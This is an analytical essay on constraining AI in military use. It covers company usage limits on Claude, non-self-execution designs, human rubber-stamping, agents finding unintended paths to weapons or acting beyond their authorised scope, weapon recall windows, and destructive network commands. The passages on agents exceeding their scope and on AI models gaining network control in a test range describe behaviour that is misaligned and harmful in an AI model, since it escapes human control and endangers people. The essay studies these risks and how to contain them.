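A company can set limits without waiting for a treaty, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes the account Anthropic gave in a court petition. The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

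Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He accepted that the military should make operational decisions, and said Anthropic's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not put its own policies above lawful missions. If a model refused a task during an operation, the people relying on it might not have time to replace it.

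The talks collapsed in late February. On 4 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent notices under two laws designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label governments have usually reserved for foreign adversaries. The designation barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work.

Two courts have since reached different results. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally under one of the laws, as TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic* reported. The ruling left in force the other designation, which was before an appeals court in Washington.

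On 25 September, the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the contract allowed (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse judged that the full court would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

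The majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Such restrictions can work on a classified network where the company sees nothing. But they lower *p* without changing *q*, so if Claude were connected to a launcher, safety would depend on Claude refusing every time.

Anthropic's limits also left Claude a large role in military operations, because a ban on autonomous warfare does not stop a model from helping people plan an attack. Fudan University cites reports that American forces used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, in the January operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

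### The terms other companies accepted

The eight companies in the Pentagon's May announcement agreed to "lawful operational use" of their models. Most of the detailed terms are not public. According to press reports described by Fudan University, Google's contract allows "any lawful government purpose" and states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control. Under the reported terms, Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions.

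Google's reported restriction on autonomous weapons resembles Anthropic's, but the government has more say over what Google's means in practice. If officials decide that one operator supervising a hundred drones is appropriate, Google may not learn of it. The clause could still matter to a Pentagon lawyer reviewing a new weapon, or give Google grounds to end the contract later.

Because the military has several suppliers, it also loses less when one of them refuses. By September it had moved most of its classified work away from Anthropic. A company can therefore keep its own model out of a weapon, but the military can use another model instead. Companies could have more influence if they all insisted on the same limit, but the Pentagon might then turn to models that anyone can download and run.

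It is reasonable to object to giving companies this influence at all, because voters do not choose their executives and a change in company policy could disrupt a military operation. But if the only standard is lawful use, the government both interprets the limit and decides, largely in secret, whether it has complied. Fudan University suggests detailed public rules that neither the companies nor the military would control alone.

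### Advice that no system can execute

Technical separation does not require the model to refuse anything. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes a design in which commercial models only analyse and recommend. The design is mainly meant to keep suppliers from controlling what a state can do, but it also limits what a faulty model can do.

Information enters the system labelled with its source. One or more models then produce structured outputs, such as summaries or lists of options, rather than executable commands. State-controlled software checks each output against its own restrictions, and people review the recommendations at set points. Only authorised people can turn a recommendation into an operational decision. The system records which model and version it used, what information went in, and what people changed.

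Wei and Shu's central rule is "non-self-execution," which means that a model's output cannot directly trigger an attack or another act with serious consequences. Like DiNapoli, they consider "human in the loop" too weak a requirement. They argue that people must also be able to reject the model's advice and trace its origins, and that difficult cases must go to a higher level of review.

The boundary is the point where a person turns the model's advice into an order, and engineers could build that step in two ways. An officer might read a recommendation and enter the order into a separate fire-control system that cannot receive anything from the model. Or the officer might press "approve", after which software sends the model's coordinates to the weapon. Wei and Shu's rule seems to allow both, but the approval button only blocks a connection that already exists, and a software fault or wrong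 permission could open that connection. With separate systems, the model's output cannot reach the weapon unless a person enters it.

Separate systems have their own drawbacks. Entering coordinates by hand takes time, and one wrong digit could send a missile to the wrong building. Someone would need to check the coordinates entered against the original evidence.

Engineers can examine this separation without measuring how likely the model is to produce a wrong output. As with the software trigger in a fuze, they can assume that every output is wrong and trace where it could go. If an output only appears on an officer's screen, nothing happens until the officer acts. If a second agent reads the same output and can send orders, the first agent has an indirect path to the weapon. Wei and Shu's paper is conceptual and reports no trial of the design, so it does not show how well the separation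 would be maintained on a real military network.

### Advice that people nearly always follow

Keeping a model away from the means to act protects much less if officers approve almost everything it recommends. In a hypothetical scenario on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, an officer has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's AI system, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds. The officer has never met the analysts who prepared the case and cannot fully audit the recommendation.

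The best-known real dispute concerns the Israeli military's Lavender system. In 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that people approved its recommendations after about 20 seconds. The military denied this, calling Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and saying its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". The public evidence is not enough to establish how long a typical approval took.

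A human approval step may add little protection. According to Fudan University, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the campaign against Iran involved 13,000 targets over 38 days, or about 342 a day. At 90 seconds each, one officer could approve a day's targets in about eight and a half hours. If one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, the campaign would include 13 wrong ones. Officers who caught half of them would let through six or seven, but officers who caught only one in ten would let through about 12, almost as many as if the system fired without approval. These error rates are invented, and experiments are needed to measure how often people follow wrong advice.

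Defenders of separation can reply that separation still slows down a faulty system. An officer who spends 90 seconds on each decision can approve at most 40 strikes an hour, whereas an agent with direct access to the weapons might order hundreds before anyone reacted. The delay gives people a chance to notice a repeated error, but it does not help when the first strike does most of the harm.

A better reply is to change what the officer has to do. The Cove proposes that the legal adviser use evidence independent of the AI to check whether the target is lawful, and that a second person approve the more dangerous strikes. The article offers these as procedures for units to try and reports no results.

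This objection is strongest against technical separation, because a separated model can do harm only through the people who follow its advice. It also applies to bans and contracts that forbid autonomous firing but allow AI to recommend targets. Those measures may stop a weapon from firing by itself, but they do not make its human operator more careful.

### Means that nobody meant to give

An agent may also find a way to act that its designers overlooked. After a year in which several AI agents acted outside their authorised scope, the ICRC warned in November that AI systems had shown the potential to act beyond the control of their developers, testers and users.

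The more systems an agent can reach, the harder it is to be sure that none of them leads to a weapon. Suppose an agent can reach 200 machines, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of offering an unintended path to a destructive tool. The chance that at least one does is about 18 percent. An agent might use such a path without intending any harm, just to finish its task.

Keeping an agent away from the means to act is especially difficult in cyber operations, because the tools it needs for useful work can often also destroy systems. For example, an agent with permission to repair a server may also have permission to erase it. An agent that analyses intelligence does not need a connection to a missile launcher, so the launcher is easier to isolate.

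Engineers can keep weapon controls on a separate network and give each agent only the few tools its job requires. They also have to re-examine the setup whenever someone connects a new system. These limits make agents less convenient for the military and may remove much of the value of those that continuously scan operational systems, such as the agents in Agent Network. An agent could still receive copies of the data through a one-way connection, which would preserve much of its analysis without letting it send commands back.

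The objection is strongest against separation that consists only of permission settings on a shared network. It also applies to contractual limits, because a contract binds the customer but does not physically stop an agent. A ban on autonomous weapons would reduce the number of weapons that can fire without a human operator, but remotely operated weapons would remain, and an agent that gained access to their controls could take the operator's place.

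### Facing a rival that does not abstain

A country that gives up autonomous weapons may have to fight one that keeps them, and would be at a disadvantage when the enemy jams its communications or when it has only seconds to respond. A government could also sign a treaty banning these weapons and secretly keep the software, which outsiders could not detect by looking at its drones.

The ICRC (2026) replies that treaties have successfully banned or restricted biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, and that governments banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread. These examples show that a ban can work without perfect trust, but some are weaker than others. Blinding lasers probably offered much less military advantage than autonomy does. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and several of Russia's European neighbours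 have recently left it because they fear an attack.

Ukraine provides some evidence on the other side. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol on autonomous weapons, even though it is at war with Russia. But Ukraine could support a protocol knowing that Russia was likely to block it, which weakens this evidence.

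Countries would lose less military capability under a narrow ban than under a broad one. Under the ICRC's proposals, they could keep predictable weapons that attack missiles or tanks, but would give up those that target people. Compliance would still be hard to verify, though inspectors might be able to examine test records and operator training.

The objection is strongest against a ban, especially one that a country's main rivals refuse to join. It also applies to companies, because a customer can replace a supplier that refuses certain work. It is weaker against technical separation, because a country can adopt this for planned strikes without other countries doing the same, and the time a person needs to enter an order rarely matters in those strikes.

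A ship facing a missile has no such time, but it does not need a general-purpose AI agent to defend itself. Navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles since around 1980. A country could keep AI agents away from all its weapons and still defend its ships with a simpler, well-tested system.

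## Which weapon actions leave time for a check or a recall

A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while the planners of an air strike may have days. Other weapon actions fall in between. The time available to approve an action is often very different from the time available to cancel it. The times in this table are order-of-magnitude estimates, because range, speed and circumstances can change any of them.

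| Action | Decision window | Recall window | Means of recall | Where a check can sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile launch | Days if planned, minutes under attack | About 30 minutes from land, about 15 from a submarine | None on operational US nuclear missiles | Before the order, or between order and launch |
| Cruise missile launch | Hours or days, less against a moving target | Minutes to hours | Data link on some conventional models | At each launch, and in flight if the link works |
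| Loitering munition | Minutes to hours | Until the final dive | Data link | At each target, or at activation if it selects its own |
| Planned air strike | Hours or days | Hours before release, under a minute after it | Radio to the crew, until release | At planning, takeoff and release |
| Artillery | Seconds to hours | About a minute | None for ordinary shells | Before each fire mission |
| Torpedo | Minutes | Minutes | Guidance wire on some models | At each launch |
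| Mine | Hours or days | Up to years | Hardly any, though some have a timer | When troops lay it |
| Air or missile defence interceptor | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to a minute or so | Self-destruct command on some models | At each launch if time allows, otherwise at activation |
| Close-in ship defence | A few seconds | A second or two | None | At activation |

### Seconds to defend a ship

An anti-ship missile that flies just above the waves stays below the ship's horizon for most of its flight. Radar waves bend slightly downwards in the atmosphere, so a radar reaches a little beyond the visible horizon. The usual approximation for its reach, in kilometres, is:

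*d* ≈ 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

Here *h*₁ is the height of the radar and *h*₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. With a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, *d* is about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 93 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second covers it in about 31 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all of this time deciding. Suppose the radar and its software need 8 seconds to establish a reliable track and the launcher needs 4 seconds to fire. The crew wants to hit the missile at least 6 km from the ship, and the interceptor takes 6 seconds to fly that far.

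| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to hitting the ship | 93 s | 31 s |
| From detection until the missile is 6 km away | 73 s | 24 s |
| Tracking, firing and the interceptor's flight | 18 s | 18 s |
| Left for a person | 55 s | 6 s |

With 55 seconds, an officer can look at the track, compare it with known flights and ask a colleague. Six seconds is enough to press a button, but leaves almost no time to find evidence beyond what the software supplied. If the officer takes ten seconds anyway, the interceptor meets the faster missile about 4 km from the ship instead of 6 km. The interception may still work, but debris from a hit that close is more likely to reach the ship, and a miss leaves less than five seconds before impact.

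The time for a check also depends on how many missiles arrive at once. If four of the slower missiles appear together and one officer has to judge them in turn, the officer has about 14 seconds for each instead of 55.

A ship can gain time by detecting the missile earlier. Raising the radar from 20 to 30 metres adds only about 4 km to the detection range, or less than five seconds against the faster missile. An aircraft carrying a radar at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the same missile from about 235 km, which gives the crew more than four minutes. The time available for a decision therefore depends on the sensors as much as on the weapons, and a navy that wants a person to approve each shot can buy sensors that provide some of the time that person needs.

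This does not help with the last line of defence, a gun that fires automatically at whatever the interceptors miss. If the gun has a range of 2 km, the faster missile crosses that distance in just over two seconds. Nobody can approve the shot in that time, so the only human check comes when the crew switches the gun to automatic.

### Strikes, shells, torpedoes and mines

A planned air strike offers the most chances for a check. People can review it while choosing the target, before the aircraft takes off and again when it arrives, and they can call the crew back by radio until the bomb is released. After release, almost no time remains, since an unguided bomb dropped from 6,000 metres takes about 35 seconds to fall, ignoring air resistance. The flight to the target often takes longer than a careful review, so using an AI agent to plan strikes creates little need to skip the human check.

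Artillery crews may also have plenty of time before they fire, but they cannot call back an ordinary shell. A ceasefire order stops later shells but not those already in the air. If six guns each fire four shells a minute at a target one minute's flight away, about 24 more shells are in the air when the first ones land on the wrong street. If the ceasefire order takes ten seconds to reach the guns, they fire another four. Gunners often limit the harm by firing a single shell first and correcting their aim, but that shell can still kill someone.

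A torpedo is much slower than a shell. At 25 metres per second, it takes almost seven minutes to cover 10 km. Some torpedoes trail a wire that lets the crew steer them or shut them down, so the crew has time to correct a mistake unless the wire breaks. A mine's recall window is far longer but, as noted earlier, its owner can hardly use it. A timer that disables the mine after a few days limits the harm even if nobody detects a mistake, but it also makes the mine useless against an enemy who arrives a day later.

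### Weapons that keep a data link

Some weapons stay in contact with their controllers after launch. Controllers can use a satellite link to send the US Navy's current conventional Tomahawk cruise missiles to a different target in flight. Many loitering munitions send back video until the final dive, so an operator who sees a child near the target can break off the attack.

A missile can be safely diverted in flight only if someone notices the mistake in time and there is a safe place for it to crash. An operator who diverts it at the last moment might send it into the next street, so planners have to choose that place before launch.

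Retargeting needs its own check because a person's approval of the original target does not cover a new one. An agent with permission to redirect a missile in flight can attack any building within the missile's remaining range. The time to decide on a new target also shrinks as the missile uses fuel, which puts pressure on the approver that did not exist before launch.

Jamming can make recall impossible. Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact, and each choice has a drawback. In a simple example, a military launches 1,000 such weapons, and 10 head for the wrong target. Controllers notice half of these mistakes in time, and the enemy jams 40 percent of the weapons before a recall could reach them.

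| If the link fails, the weapon | Mistaken strikes | Sound strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Continues to its last target | 7 | 990 |
| Breaks off the attack | 3 | 594 |

Breaking off prevents four mistaken strikes but gives up 396 sound ones. It is better only if a mistaken strike does more than 99 times as much harm as a sound strike does good. The enemy can also change these numbers by putting jammers around the targets it most wants to protect.

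A commander could instead require each weapon to receive a final confirmation just before it enters the jammed area, so that someone can check the target again using recent information. If jamming covers the last five minutes of a 20-minute flight, operators can recall the weapon only during the first 15 minutes and cannot respond to changes at the target after that. This may be acceptable for a tank on an empty road, but civilians could easily arrive at a building in a city in those five minutes.

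### Why operational nuclear missiles have no recall

In test firings, US Trident ballistic missiles carry a flight-termination system that can destroy them if they go off course, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves*. Missiles deployed with nuclear warheads have no such system.

Operational nuclear missiles have no recall mainly because of fear of sabotage. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) describes this as a deliberate choice, made because hostile radio signals might disable the missiles. During the Cold War, the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command refused to put the self-destruct system used on test missiles on operational ones, in case the Soviet Union found a way to blow them all up in flight. On a test range, nobody is trying to steal the code, and losing a missile costs only money.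 In a war, one stolen set of codes could disable many missiles at once, whereas a faulty engine disables only one.

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that the country responsible for an accidental launch must notify the other immediately and make every effort to destroy the weapon or render it harmless (Frankel 1990, *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*). Almost two decades later, the United States had deployed no means of doing this remotely. Allen and Levin wrote in 2024 that this was still true.

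To guard against sabotage, Frankel proposes a random destruct code that can be tried only a limited number of times. A 32-digit binary code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an enemy with 100 guesses has about a 1 in 43 million chance of finding it. A spy could still steal the code, so Frankel suggests storing parts of it in different places. Leaders who had irrevocably decided to attack could send a second code that permanently switches off the missile's destruct receiver.

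Allen and Levin think that modern encryption makes a secure one-way link practical. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for about five minutes, and it then coasts for another 20 to 25. A signal could reach it throughout that time. Hot gas around the warhead then blocks radio waves for most of its descent, which lasts about a minute.

The country under attack would also have to know that the recall had worked. Disarming the warhead is the cheapest method, but Frankel rejects relying on it alone because the other side's radar would still show an incoming warhead. Even a conventional explosion might be staged to look like the warhead's destruction. He therefore considers detonating the warhead in space at very low yield, which the other side could confirm from the X-rays. Allen and Levin list disarming as an option, but a target country that could not verify it might retaliate anyway.

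The useful recall window can be shorter than the flight because the other side may retaliate before the missile lands. If it launches its own missiles 20 minutes after detecting an attack, destroying the first missile at minute 25 prevents one explosion but not the retaliation. Being able to recall a missile could also tempt a president to launch more readily. Frankel mentions the worry that leaders might "play chicken" with missiles they expect to destroy in flight, though he finds it unrealistic given the previous 40 years of history. Retired submarine commanders he consulted were uneasy because the extra equipment might make the weapon less reliable.

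Frankel notes that nuclear-armed cruise missiles are easier to recall in principle, because they can take hours to reach their targets and their guidance computers could steer them to an uninhabited area after receiving a coded message. He expected this to need much less redesign than changes to ballistic warheads, so cruise missiles lack a recall system more because of policy than because of physical limits.

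### Launching while under attack

A country that fears losing its land-based missiles in a first strike can plan to fire them while the enemy's missiles are still in flight, which is called launching under attack. According to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023), the United States adopted this posture in 1979 because planners feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy its Minuteman missiles and their command centres.

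A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, but steps before and after the president's decision take up most of that time, according to the schedule in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019).

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that an attack is under way |
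| 4 to 9 | Staff notify the president and call advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command explains the threat and the options |
| 10 to 17 | Ground radars confirm the missiles, and the president deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | The Pentagon verifies the president's identity and sends the order |
| 20 to 22 | Launch crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
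| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

Blair's schedule leaves the president up to seven minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten minutes, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, puts the time at two or three minutes at best. The estimates probably differ because they allow different amounts of time for the other steps, but even the longest is short for an irreversible decision.

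Missiles fired from submarines near the American coast could arrive in about 15 minutes. Even if the president chose an option as soon as the briefing ended, at minute 10, the remaining steps on Blair's schedule would take another five minutes, so the first American missiles would launch at about the time the first warheads landed.

The warning system includes a check similar to the rule for fuzes, since it compares two sources that rely on different physics. Satellites detect heat, while ground radars track the missiles themselves, so a reflection that causes a false satellite warning should not also cause one on radar (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). But the radars can identify missiles only about 10 minutes after launch, and a president under pressure might give the order before the radar results arrive. The Pentagon could then send the order to the crews in about one minute.

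In 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false and did not pass it on as an attack. Allen and Levin argue that if he had, and the Soviet Union had retaliated, his superiors would have realised their mistake within minutes but would have had no way to stop the missiles.

AI could speed up some of the early steps and leave the president more time. Falcone and colleagues describe a risk of this with a fictional warning officer in 2028 who has less than two minutes to assess an alert. The officer can no longer check the alert against the raw sensor data because new machine-learning tools have made the data inaccessible. Real missile attacks are so rare that developers would have to train such a tool mostly on simulations, and it might misclassify a new type of North Korean missile.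 The extra time would help little if the president spent it considering a wrong assessment that nobody else could check.

Falcone and colleagues build on Winnefeld's argument for a delayed response. They propose that the president could respond to a warning by ordering an attack for a later time, then cancel it if the warning proved false. If the enemy's attack was real and killed the president, the forces would still carry out the order. The president could recall the order only before launch, so recall would not require a radio link to a missile in flight. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might fake a convincing warning on several systems, wait for the order and then cut communications so that the president could not cancel it.

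The proposal also depends on enough weapons surviving. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survived a first strike. American submarines at sea are even harder to destroy, and in Blair's schedule they fire only after Russian warheads have begun to land. Bombers would take 8 to 12 hours to begin their attacks, and the president could call them back for much of that time. For the land-based missiles, the president would have to give up some of the speed the posture was designed to provide.

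Defenders of the existing posture reply that it allows the president to launch on a warning but does not require it. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, makes this point and adds that American forces can withstand an initial attack. A reply to the physicist Frank von Hippel, published by the Arms Control Association, argues that the option deters an attack because an enemy might spend thousands of warheads on silos that were already empty. The option can deter without being used, but only if the enemy believes that a president might use it, and that same belief could lead a president to use it on a false alarm.

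The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, has looked for ways to give presidents more time without settling that argument. It suggests improving sensors and deciding in advance what information a president would need after a first explosion, and how soon. It considers an attack on the national leadership the most worrying case for decision time, because a president who waits could be killed before deciding.

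### Three launches that nobody ordered

In peacetime a crew has no reason to hurry, so it can take as long as necessary over a check. Three accidental launches happened under those conditions, during an inspection, a drill and a training flight.

On 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew about 125 km into Pakistan and damaged a wall in a residential area, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap*. It hurt nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later and at first blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). In August, after an inquiry, the air force said three officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed them.

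The air force gave more detail in a court filing that became public in 2024. The missile's combat connectors stayed attached to a junction box, according to Organiser's *IAF discloses factors behind accidental firing of BrahMos Missile* (2024). The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan* quotes the finding that the convoy commander failed to ensure the crew disconnected all the loaded missiles before the launcher moved. If the crew had detached the connectors, a later mistake by them should not have been able to fire the missile.

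Pakistan rejected India's closure of the inquiry and repeated its demand for a joint investigation, according to Asia News Network's *Pakistan rejects India's 'purported closure' of inquiry into missile accidentally fired* (2022). Kazmi, in a study for a Pakistani research institute, rules out an accident and thinks India most likely fired the missile deliberately. The public evidence does not establish this, but the suspicion itself is a harm that India could not undo by dismissing officers. A missile faster than sound covers 125 km in less than about seven minutes, so India would have had to warn Pakistan almost at once for the warning to arrive before the missile. If the crew had any way to destroy the missile in flight, they did not use it successfully.

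On 1 July 2016, a Taiwanese navy patrol vessel in harbour at Kaohsiung accidentally fired a Hsiung Feng III anti-ship missile, which flew about 75 km and hit a Taiwanese fishing boat. DW's *Taiwan admits accidental missile launch* (2016) reports that the boat's skipper died and three crew members were injured. A defence ministry source told Defense News (2016) that a sailor had switched the system from simulation mode to combat mode and had given the missile a simulated target 40 nautical miles (about 74 km) away, about the same distance as the fishing boat.

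The navy said the sergeant had fired without any superior present, according to Central News Agency's *Soldier fires missile without any supervisors present* (2016). The ministry's August report blamed poor supervision and a failure to follow protocol, and the navy's chief of staff said unclear instructions had also contributed (Chen, *MND explains cause of missile incident*). A second person at the console might have noticed the wrong mode. After launch there was little time to intervene, because a supersonic missile covers 75 km in about four minutes or less. In that time, someone would have had to realise the missile was real, work out that a boat was in its path and find a way to stop it.

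On 7 August 2018, a Spanish Eurofighter on a NATO training mission over Estonia accidentally fired an air-to-air missile. The missile hit no aircraft and hurt nobody, but the accident happened about 60 km from the Russian border. The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Estonia concludes its investigation of AMRAAM air-to-air missile incident last year* (2019) attributes the accident to the pilot's failure to follow safety rules, reports no systematic error and describes the existing rules as sufficient.

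That last conclusion seems generous. The Eurofighter normally requires the pilot to take several steps before it fires, but a mode for visual combat can skip some of them, according to CSIS's *Spanish Eurofighter Performs Unauthorized Missile Launch During NATO Exercise*. The mode lets a pilot fire faster in a close fight, but it leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake in training. Forbidding its use with live missiles would help, but the pilot in this case had already broken rules.

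The missile was supposed to destroy itself after such an accident, but DW reported at the time that it might have reached the ground still armed. ERR News reports in *Defence ministry ends Spanish missile investigation, pilot error to blame* that searchers found neither the missile nor any debris, so it is unclear whether the self-destruct mechanism worked. The ministry notes that exercises take place in areas cleared of civil aircraft. Because of that limit, set beforehand, the missile posed no threat to an airliner even though every check on the shot itself had failed.

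### Matching the check to the action

People can individually check planned air strikes, most artillery missions, torpedo launches and cruise missile launches, and ballistic missile strikes that leaders choose to make when not under attack. In these cases, the weapons themselves seldom make a human check impossible.

For close-in guns and mines, people can check only the decision to activate the weapon. A close-in gun leaves no time for a later check, and a mine leaves plenty of time but usually has no link to a person. Interceptors sometimes allow a check of each shot. In the earlier example, the crew could check each shot against the slower missile but could not meaningfully do so against the faster one. A drone that waits for approval of each target loses that check if it is set to continue alone once an enemy jams it.

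Recall is a further safeguard for aircraft that have not released their weapons and for munitions with a working communications link. Planners should not count on it where the enemy is likely to jam communications, which is often where the most important targets are.

Defensive fire can also cause irreversible harm, for example when an interceptor hits an airliner. Limits on what the system may engage can reduce this risk if they use the right measurement. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second, so a speed limit barely separates it from a missile flying at 300 metres per second, 5 metres above the water. An altitude limit separates them easily, because the airliner is about 10 km up. A ship that must also stop missiles diving from high altitude cannot rely on altitude, so its crew would need to keep airliners out of the area or find time to check each target.

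## Which destructive network commands can be checked, contained or undone

The danger of a destructive network command depends on whether someone can approve it before it goes out, whether anything limits how far it spreads, and whether anyone can reverse its effect. People who fire a missile know roughly how far it can fly and how much it can destroy, but the sender of a network command may know neither its reach nor its damage, because it can spread to machines the sender has never heard of. However, people can often restore a computer that has lost its data.

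### Months to get in, minutes to do damage

In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Investigators concluded that the hackers had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months, but the attacks on the three companies began within half an hour of each other. Staff then went to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours.

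A military planning an operation like this has months to approve it. It can check the plan before operators enter the network and again before they damage anything. The second check matters more, because the same access lets operators either read files or erase them. An officer who approved the entry may not have known what the operators would later be able to destroy.

A commander may still have only hours to use access to a network if its owner is about to find the intruders or replace the software that let them in. But if the access is lost, the attacker usually loses only an opportunity.

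AI agents may shorten the months of preparation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of the network's research section in every completed run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, but its median run took 42.6 hours.

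The test was easier than a real operation because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A real network is also larger and has people using it. But if access takes a day instead of six months, lawyers and officers lose most of their time to study the target. An agent may also go straight from access to damage unless something forces it to wait. Administrative control of a network usually includes the power to erase it, so the agent would have to stop for approval before it gains that control.

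### NotPetya, Viasat and CrowdStrike

On 27 June 2017, malicious software now called NotPetya reached computers in Ukraine through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Within hours it had also disabled computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The United States and Britain later blamed the Russian military. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time, later confirmed an American government estimate of more than $10 billion in damage.

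The attackers who released NotPetya could choose the date, so they had as much time as they wanted for approval. They failed to limit the spread, or did not try. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying gave victims no way to recover their data. Maersk lost nearly every copy of the records that control access to its network. It recovered them from an office in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected one copy before the attack. The company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days.

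On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attack disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. The damage stayed within that network, but it affected customers across Europe. In Germany, operators lost their remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept producing electricity. Viasat said the attack had not ruined the modems permanently, but modems that could not connect could not be repaired over the network, so the company shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

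The third disruption was an accident. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers, and on 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that made Windows machines crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then the update had disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 percent of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

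Withdrawing CrowdStrike's update protected machines that had not yet received it, but did nothing for those that had already crashed. Many could not start normally, so they could not download a correction, and someone had to repair each one by hand. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours of work. CrowdStrike needed about ten days to get 99 percent of its customers' Windows machines back online.

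| | Time for approval | Limit on the spread | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | As long as the senders wanted | None that worked | Companies rebuilt their systems, but the losses remained |
| Viasat | As long as the senders wanted | One network, across many countries | Mostly by replacing modems |
| CrowdStrike | Hours or days, at some risk to customers | Only the withdrawal after 78 minutes | By hand, over about ten days |

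In each case, recovery depended on something the command had not disabled. Maersk had a disconnected copy in Ghana, and the Ukrainian electricity companies had switches that staff could work by hand. Viasat's modems and CrowdStrike's customers could no longer receive repairs through the usual channel. Before calling a command reversible, people should therefore check that the means of reversing it would still work after it runs.

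### Why a sender can misjudge the reach

A simple model shows how easily a command can spread further than its sender expects. Suppose a command enters one network, and each network it reaches has connections to *c* others. If it has a chance *e* of crossing each connection, every affected network passes it on to *m* = *c* × *e* others on average. The expected number of networks affected is:

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *m*), as long as *m* is below 1

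With 50 connections per network, small changes in *e* make a large difference.

| Chance of crossing each connection | *m* | Expected networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.8% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 1.96% | 0.98 | 50 |
| More than 2% | Over 1 | It may keep growing until few vulnerable networks are left |

A sender who estimates the chance of spread from one network to another at 1 percent when it is 2.5 percent expects to affect two networks but may affect thousands. Testing on a copy of the target network would not reveal this mistake, because the copy leaves out connections the sender does not know about.

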